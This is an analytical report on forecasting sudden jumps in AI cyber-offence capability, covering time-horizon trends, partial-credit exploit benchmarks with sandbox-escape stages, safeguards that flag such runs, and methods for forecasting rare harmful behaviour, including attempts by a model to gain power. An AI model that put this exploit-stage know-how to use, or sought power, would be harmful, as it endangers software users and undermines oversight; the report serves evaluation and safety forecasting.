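To check whether the February estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range may give a forecaster false confidence because it accounts for the choice of models but not for the choice of tasks, errors in task length or a change in the rate of progress. The estimate made three months earlier was eight months, far outside the range. The next two models were also far from the trends that range implied.

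The results also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it sets so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their horizons. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so horizons measured under the limit probably understate how fast the best achievable performance is growing. On the other hand, if a model learns to use fewer tokens, its measured horizon rises under the limit even if it could already solve the same tasks with more tokens.

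METR's software results show a much smaller break. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. A forecaster watching software horizons would have seen little sign of the jump in cybersecurity, even after it happened.

### Other estimates for cybersecurity

Two other studies used METR's method on public security benchmarks. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models released between 2019 and mid-2025 on five sets of tasks, ranging from one-line terminal commands to competition problems that took experts a day. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Peters ran each model once per task and estimated most task lengths with AI assistance.

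The research firm Lyptus later did a larger study with ten professional security experts. It found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

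| Study | Doubling time | Example of a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | About 5 months since 2019 | 6 minutes at 50%, best models of mid-2025 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours at 50%, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 16 minutes at 80%, Sonnet 4.5 |

The recent doubling times are similar, at 4.7 to 5.7 months. But the Lyptus study is not independent of Peters's, because it uses the same five benchmarks, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Despite this overlap, the two studies' estimates of growth since 2019 differ by a factor of two.

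Their task lengths may explain much of that difference. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, lists the range of times for each benchmark. For InterCode-CTF, a set of beginners' challenges, Peters had estimated 10 seconds to 10 minutes, while Lyptus used 4.5 to 41 minutes. Peters's longest task took 25 hours, and Lyptus's took just under seven. Longer times for easy tasks raise the horizons of old models, and shorter times for hard tasks lower those of new models, so growth looks slower.

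The horizons differ even more. At Peters's rate of growth, a 6-minute horizon in mid-2025 would have reached about 20 minutes by the release of Opus 4.6, but Lyptus measured three hours. New task lengths and larger budgets probably account for much of this ninefold gap, so combining the two studies into one series would create an artificial jump.

Raising the token budget alone can lengthen a model's time horizon substantially. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, as much as ten months of progress at the rate since 2024. Some of the gain may be luck, since the model retried only the tasks it had failed.

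### Do other domains follow the same trend?

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for scientific questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and software ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they grew at a similar rate and trailed by about two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling roughly every 20 months, although METR had to measure it with an entirely different method. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

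A forecaster who knows little about a new domain could start by assuming a doubling time of two to six months. But the sample favours fast domains. METR needed benchmarks with published scores for many models, and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. The comparison also leaves out the main skills of common occupations such as nursing and management.

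In some domains the method does not work. On video questions, models did nearly as well on hour-long videos as on short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending such a shallow curve gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which reflects the shallow slope more than the model's ability. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had slopes below 0.25.

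For benchmarks with only an overall score available, METR calculated the horizon by assuming a slope of 0.6. This assumption can exaggerate the jump in the horizon when scores jump. The true slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is much steeper than 0.6. When METR used the assumed slope there, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared to have a far longer horizon than its predecessors, though the task-level data showed only a modest gain.

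### Has exponential growth already ended?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-curve fits METR's data just as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

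The comparison of errors favours the S-curve for two reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future horizons. The S-curve has three parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fits the exponential to their logarithms. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Missing a three-hour horizon by 30 minutes counts 900 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by one minute, even though the second is a larger percentage error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

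METR's general response to such curves is that it has seen no sign of slower growth and that early data leave the ceiling almost unconstrained. New results soon contradicted the simple S-curve, which levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the frontier models on either side of that point, June 2025, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was about 200 minutes. METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date on the preprint, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate is wide, but even its lower end is slightly above the adjusted ceiling.

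Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for the gains from training it to reason. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to do so in June 2026. The model's forecasts were close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish between them. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months does not support a slowdown. But the model allows for renewed growth after a further breakthrough, and its supporters could attribute almost any continued progress to one. They would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough to make the disagreement testable.

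In early 2026, some observers expected growth in time horizons to return to a slower pace that year or the next, for a different reason. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and these observers attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it took a sizable share, that spending could grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

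A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend by November. A fitted trend is slow to show recent changes, but other evidence also suggests that progress had not slowed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic that month, attributed most of the company's faster progress to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The gains from reinforcement learning may still have weakened as expected, with faster research making up the difference. The prediction also covers 2027, so it has failed only for its first year.

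### How much do the horizons depend on METR's choices?

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much other reasonable choices would have changed the estimates. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive, because the model's horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks. Using only METR's private tasks lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from five public research tasks where the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

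Whether the public tasks are included affects whether there was a jump. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 appeared to be 2.4 times as long two and a half months later. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. If the same is true of Opus 4.5, the horizon on private tasks grew by a factor of about 1.4, which is close to the trend.

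The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. A model can therefore appear to have a shorter 50% horizon because it makes fewer simple mistakes, and comparing both horizons helps to reveal such effects.

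Estimated task lengths are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty at every step of the calculation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all tasks take twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Errors that grow with task length would change the growth rate. Such errors could occur if METR's most skilled testers attempted the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

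Nguyen and Fithian examined whether horizons measure what they appear to measure. METR's usual method assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and gives each model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation curve and used one slope for all models. Their estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 of their measures, and the improvement was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential trend. Release dates are not used to calculate horizons, so the statistical model does not create the pattern over time.

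But they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal steps on METR's chart do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Moving from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon hardly changed a model's chance of success on tasks of any length. If future tasks of 20 to 100 hours turned out to be equally difficult, a small gain in ability could multiply the horizon by five, and METR's chart would show a jump. Scores on tasks of fixed lengths would show whether the gain was real.

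Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges METR's chart by comparing horizons extrapolated from it with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need little knowledge of an existing project.

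If the gap between tests and real work stayed constant, it would only delay the effects of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026 because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer, and forecasts based on METR's rate would become less accurate each year. Four months of data from one company is too little to confirm this, but the data is about real work, which most users of a forecast care about.

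### Estimating task length without timing people

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and they often fail to finish. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task lengths from AI results instead. The method first estimates each task's difficulty based on which models solve it. It then uses tasks with known human times to fit a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of time. That line gives approximate human times for tasks in other benchmarks that nobody has timed.

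The approach would let a forecaster put a newly jumped benchmark on the same scale as METR's tasks. But it needs several models that solve some of the tasks and fail others, and before a jump almost every result is a failure. A crude calculation for the Firefox test, assuming a slope of 0.6, shows the problem. Opus 4.6's success rate of 0.8% implies that the tasks are eight doublings longer than its 12-hour horizon, or about 3,100 hours of expert work. If Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours, its 72.4% would imply that the same tasks take about five hours. Results from more models would narrow that range, but most would come only after the jump.

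The relationship between a task's difficulty and the time people take to do it may also not hold outside the range of times that have been measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons were almost identical to a simple rescaling of their own estimates of general ability. The exponential trend may therefore be better evidence that ability is growing steadily than that models can handle tasks of a given number of hours. Task lengths inferred from AI results would not provide an independent check on those hours.

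## Could a jump be seen before the score moves?

A success rate near zero can hide steady progress, because a model that fails every task may still be getting further into each one. Forecasters can look for that progress by giving partial credit, counting the steps a model completes, or running it so often that very rare successes show up. These measurements often show improvement before the full success rate rises, but they have been much worse at predicting how far it will then rise.

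### Partial credit on the Firefox test

*Firefox 147* reports that Sonnet 4.6 achieved either partial control of the program or a working exploit in 4.4% of trials on the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 in 15.2% and Mythos Preview in 84.0%. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was already well above zero. Its 38 successes in 250 trials put its true rate between about 11% and 20%, a range of 0.7 in log-odds. The range for working exploits alone is 3.4, because Opus 4.6 produced only two.

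Extrapolating from the first two scores would have predicted less than half of the rise that followed. The score rose by 1.36 log-odds from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6, and another rise of that size would put the next model at 41%. The actual rise was 3.38 log-odds. The 41% forecast also relies on comparing models from two product lines, and it is sensitive to Sonnet 4.6's score. In a later run that Anthropic published in May, Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.8%, and using that score instead lowers the forecast to 25%.

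The forecast for full exploits would have been far worse. Only 2 of Opus 4.6's 38 successes (5%) were full exploits. Had that share stayed the same, a 41% rate of any success would have meant about 2% full success, but Mythos Preview achieved 72.4%. The full success rate is the rate of any success multiplied by the share of successes that are full. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the rate of any success grew 5.5-fold and the full share grew 16-fold, so most of the jump came from finishing exploits, which the rate of any success does not measure.

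| Model | Any success | Full success | Full successes as a share of any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |

Partial credit gave a better early signal for the Opus models. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, full successes rose only from two to three, while all successes, including partial ones, rose from 38 to 88. In log-odds, the overall success rate rose by 1.1, 1.4 and 1.1 over the three releases from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, which is close to a straight line. Repeating the first increase would have predicted 62% for Opus 4.8, which scored 68.8%. Repeating the second would have predicted 90% for Opus 5, which scored 87.2%. Two releases before any Opus model passed 50% on full exploits, someone following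 only these models would have known that they were improving.

They would still have missed the size of that last rise. Multiplying the 90% forecast by Opus 4.8's 13% share of full successes gives about 12% for Opus 5, less than a quarter of its actual 52.4%.

A model can have at least partial success in most trials while rarely having full success. When Anthropic removed the crashes from the two most exploitable bugs, Mythos Preview had at least partial success in 85.2% of trials, slightly more than on the original test, but full success in only 4.4%. Across results with at least partial success in 84% to 87% of trials, full success rates have been 4.4%, 52.4% and 72.4%.

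Partial credit also reaches a ceiling, after which only the higher grades separate the models. Anthropic reports that on OSS-Fuzz, where a model has to find a new flaw and exploit it, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all earned some credit on 79% to 80% of targets, but earned the top grade on 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively.

### Finding the step where models stop

Partial credit is more informative if it has enough levels to show where attempts fail. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. The model receives a known bug and its patch. Automatic checks record each capability it demonstrates, so a failed attempt still earns credit for how far it got. The table counts the bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts. It splits the top tier into its two capabilities.

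| Stage | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the bug | 24 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Gains control inside the engine's sandbox | 12 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Gains control beyond the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Redirects the program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Runs its own code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

A test that scored only the last row would give each of the first three models a zero, but the table shows that they mostly stop at the sandbox. Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts ended with widely varying amounts of their budget left, which suggests that more time alone would not have got the models past the sandbox.

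Knowing where a model stops doesn't tell us how close it is to escaping the sandbox. Opus 4.7 gained control inside the sandbox on 12 bugs but never escaped it. If those bugs were equally hard, its true chance of escaping on each could still be as high as about 22%. Progress at the lower stages doesn't reliably predict escape either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more bugs than GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it.

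ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview, too late to provide early warning of that model. The next models were its first real test as an early indicator. In the following table, the average is the number of capabilities per attempt in runs where the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The exploits are from all 410 runs, with and without that prompting.

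| Model | Average capabilities, out of 16 | Full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 (24%) |
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 (32%) |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.61 | 222 (54%) |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average almost doubled, while full exploits rose 50-fold. Anthropic's figures show the two measures rising together across all five models, so a forecaster who could predict the average on this test could make a reasonable guess at the rate of full exploits. The relation is much more consistent than on the Firefox test, probably because the 16 levels here cover the difficult final stages, while the Firefox test's single level of partial credit does not. But a forecaster in June had no models with averages between 5.56 and 10 to calibrate the relation.

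The average also depends on the software. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that urged the model to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but got beyond the sandbox on one bug instead of two. The same prompts cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended in technical failures. Someone comparing scores from different set-ups could mistake either change for a trend.

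### Testing the hard step separately

Another approach is to start the model partway through a task. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 recent Firefox security patches and asked them to trigger the flaw each patch had fixed. In a second test, they gave a model a working crash and asked it to build a full exploit. The second test measures the last part of the task directly, so a model that is weak at the first part doesn't automatically score zero.

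Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Mythos Preview triggered 14. The models are listed in order of ability, although Anthropic released Opus 4.8 after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 produced two full exploits and Mythos Preview produced eight. A difference of three in flaws triggered therefore went with a fourfold difference in full exploits, the result that matters to an attacker.

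The same researchers found an even sharper contrast on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed the system through 13 of them, Opus 4.8 through 15 and Mythos Preview through 18. The first three models produced no full exploits, but Mythos Preview produced eight. The earlier models' crash counts were little help in predicting that jump. Their failed attempts were more informative when read closely, because in several trials Opus 4.8 had several of the necessary pieces but could not combine them.

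Counting a flaw as solved after one success in three attempts also hides differences in reliability. Xiao and colleagues ran three of the models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws in all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

### Steps completed and token budgets

On long tasks, a score of zero may mean only that the attempt ran out of tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, and no tested model has solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million tokens would have recorded 0% for every model, however much the models differed in ability.

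AISI therefore plots the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, with a separate curve for each model and budgets of up to 100 million tokens. If a model's curve is still rising at the budget limit, its score of zero partly reflects the budget, and a larger one might produce full successes without any new model. AISI believes this is the case at 100 million tokens, particularly for recent models. A flat curve suggests an obstacle that extra tokens won't overcome, although limits on time or turns can also flatten it.

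*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The budgets reached between 10 and 1,000 times the usual ones, and models could submit answers repeatedly. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath (mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line work) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge). Newer models again did best at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

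A forecaster could therefore look for an early sign of a jump by running the current model with a very large budget and treating its new successes as a preview of what the next model will do with a normal one. This assumes that success at a large budget carries over, which it may not. In one version of McFadyen and colleagues' test, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct and could submit up to 999 times. Some of the gain at large budgets comes from that feedback, which a user with a real problem may not have.

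Step counts can also stall just short of the end. AISI's newer simulation, Doing Life, adds basic security measures to a similar network and has 23 steps. On their best attempts, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached step 21 and Opus 5 reached step 22, but none of them finished. Opus 5 also completed fewer steps on average than the other two, despite getting further on its best attempt. A forecaster cannot tell from a best attempt of 22 steps out of 23 when a model will complete the last one.

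### Sampling a rare success thousands of times

If a task has no useful intermediate steps, evaluators can measure very low success rates by brute force. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They sample a model's answers until a set number r of them pass, then divide by the number of samples K:

p ≈ r / K

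The relative error in an estimated success rate is roughly 1/√r, where r is the number of successes, so ten successes give an estimate to within about a third, whatever the rate. With enough samples, forecasters can plot a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 as separate points on a curve.

The 250 trials per model were too few to measure the rate of progress before the Firefox jump, but thousands of trials on older models could have measured it.

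Hu and colleagues then fitted a curve relating the success rate to the number of parameters N in a family of models:

p(N) = exp(−c × N^−α)

Here c and α are constants that the researchers estimate from small models. Under this formula, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion every time a model's size doubles. Suppose the rate is 0.01% at one size and 0.1% at twice that size, so that −ln p falls by a quarter. The rate would be 0.6%, 2%, 5% and 11% after the next four doublings, and would reach 50% only at the eighth. On a test with few questions, scores would stay at zero for the first sizes and then rise, although the underlying curve is smooth.

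Hu and colleagues used only smaller models to predict the code-generation score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% before they trained it. The conditions were favourable, though, because the models came from one family with the same training method, and the prediction reached only as far as the next size. They also found tasks on which performance improved faster than their formula allows. On such a task, a forecast based on tiny success rates would predict the jump later than it happens.

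Cost is the main obstacle for agents. An attempt at a short programming problem costs very little, but Lee and Brumley's runs cost an average of about $30 each for Opus 4.7 and $204 for Mythos Preview. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, observing ten successes takes about 10,000 runs. One point on the curve would therefore cost roughly $300,000 for Opus 4.7 or $2 million for Mythos Preview. Xiao and colleagues made only 50 attempts per flaw, which still required 900 runs per model. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a flaw could still have a true success rate of up to about 6% on it.

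An average success rate can also mislead when tasks differ. A benchmark score of 0.1% could mean that the model has a small chance of solving every task, or that it always solves one task in a thousand and has no chance on the rest. The formula may fit the first case. In the second, more samples of the same tasks don't help predict when the others will become solvable, so evaluators should report success rates for each task as well as the average.

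### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the differences between individual prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict harmful behaviour that is too rare to appear in a small test but likely to appear once a model handles far more requests. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, and convert it into a score:

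ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then look only at the prompts with the highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as record floods, the share of prompts above a high score should follow a simple pattern:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the test and extend the line. To forecast the highest probability among n prompts, they find the score that 1 in n prompts should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

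Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. The line then gives about 5% for the most dangerous in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000. The test found nothing above 1%, but a product with many users would soon receive prompts that succeed much more often.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, on behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by the model to gain power. The method predicts what one model will do as people use it more, but it doesn't directly predict what the next model will do. A forecaster could fit the line for several successive models and extrapolate the changes in a and b, but this second extrapolation would add its own errors.

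The method is still useful around a jump because it helps estimate when the practical effects will appear. Opus 4.6's 0.8% on the Firefox test looks negligible if a user makes one attempt, but someone who can make thousands of attempts from different starting points, and check automatically which ones worked, needs only one to succeed. But the method assumes that new prompts resemble the tested ones, while an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and may find ones that work better than the line predicts.

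### Fine-tuning as a preview

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that perform no better than chance today can show when a later model will do better. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. It has four steps:

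1. Fine-tune several small models on different amounts of data for the task.
2. For each amount of data, find how good a model has to be before its score rises above chance.
3. Fit a curve to how that threshold moves as the amount of data grows.
4. Extend the curve back towards almost no data, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

The researchers measure how good a model is by its pre-training loss L, which falls as models improve. In simplified form, the score for a model fine-tuned on an amount of data D is:

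score = chance + k × max(0, E(D) − L)

The score stays at chance while the loss is above a threshold, E(D), and rises at a rate k once the loss falls below it. More data raises E(D), so weaker models cross it.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on four language benchmarks where larger open models had already shown a jump, including the MMLU exam and a set of mathematical word problems. Using only small models, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. A forecaster working on a new task can't know beforehand whether the method will work for it. The method also predicts only when scores will rise above chance, not how high they will go.

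The fine-tuning method would be harder to apply to agents, because it needs examples of successful attempts, which are scarce when current models almost never succeed. A jump can also come from a new training method, which a curve fitted to pre-training loss would miss. In domains such as cybersecurity, a researcher who fine-tunes a model to see whether it is close to a dangerous ability may give it that ability, so the experiment needs the same protection as the more capable model it is meant to predict.

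### Who can take these measurements?

Most of the evidence on early indicators became public too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic published the 15.2% figure for Opus 4.6 in the same document as Mythos Preview's 84.0%. Before that, outsiders knew only that Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, there was also no public exploit benchmark hard enough to capture what it could do, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

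ExploitBench's software is now public, so outsiders can run it, but the models' safeguards block the measurement. Anthropic reports that its filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs by Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 earned no credit with safeguards on, not even for partial control. An outside forecaster would have seen scores stay at zero while the rate of full or partial success without safeguards nearly doubled, from 35.2% to 68.8%. Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview only because of an agreement with Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and passed on the transcripts for checking.

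Developers can also test a model before its training is complete, and they sometimes share unfinished versions. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, and the later one did better. Running a test with many levels of partial credit on successive versions would show a jump as it happens, weeks before release. For outsiders, the closest substitute is the partial scores that developers publish. These help most when they cover every stage of the task, come from runs with the same budget for old and new models, and are published before the next model is released.

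## How well do experts and forecasters predict jumps?

Experts' forecasts of AI benchmark scores have rarely been accurate, even though experts can consider facts that test scores leave out. Panels underestimated most of the jumps for which forecasts were recorded, often by a wide margin, and nobody has shown that they predict better than a simple trend. They did better just after a jump, when they already knew the new score. They overestimated some effects outside benchmarks.

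### How an elicitation works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of roughly monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how it works:

1. The organisers choose a panel. They invited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, using criteria such as citations. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public.
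2. Panellists give quantiles. For a future score, each one names the values that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.
3. The organisers aggregate the answers, usually by taking the median of the panellists' middle estimates.
4. Once the outcome is known, they score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score if they report what they really believe.

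For yes-or-no questions, the best-known proper rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a quantile τ with forecast x and outcome y, a common rule is:

- τ(y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − τ)(x − y) if the outcome is below it

The penalty for a 75th-percentile forecast is therefore three times as large for each point the forecast is too low as for each point it is too high.

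A panel's median says little about how sure its members are. FRI also averages everyone's full distributions into a pooled one, whose variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across LEAP's questions, the two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%, so looking only at a typical expert's uncertainty misses about half of the variation. Even when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, averaging them this way produces a pooled distribution that is not.

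Forecasts can also depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the people FRI invited but only 8% of those who answered, although giving them more weight hardly changed the results. Wording may matter more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, in surveys about when AI will match humans at every task, asking about the same definition in different ways moved the answer by 10 to 15 years. Questions about a score on a named benchmark leave less room for wording to change the answer.

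### Jumps that forecasters missed

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters from the company Hypermind predicted the best scores for June 2022 on two benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The best model had scored about 7% on MATH when the benchmark came out in January 2021. The forecasters expected 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%. In log-odds, models improved nearly four times as much as predicted on MATH and about twice as much on MMLU.

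Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did. A year later, after seeing the jump, he made new forecasts for July 2023. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Two results are weak evidence of good calibration, but this time he underestimated progress only on MMLU.

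The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the AI results that later occurred. Specialists gave 21% to the result on MATH, 25% to that on MMLU and 44% to that on QuALITY, a reading test. Superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

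Experts surveyed by LEAP have since made similar errors. In summer 2025 the best model scored 19% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Measured in log-odds, the score rose more than seven times as fast as the median forecast implied.

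Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that the previous best models had each solved one. With so few problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%, so the result alone is weak evidence that the forecast was off by four years. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

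The median expert in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 expected METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

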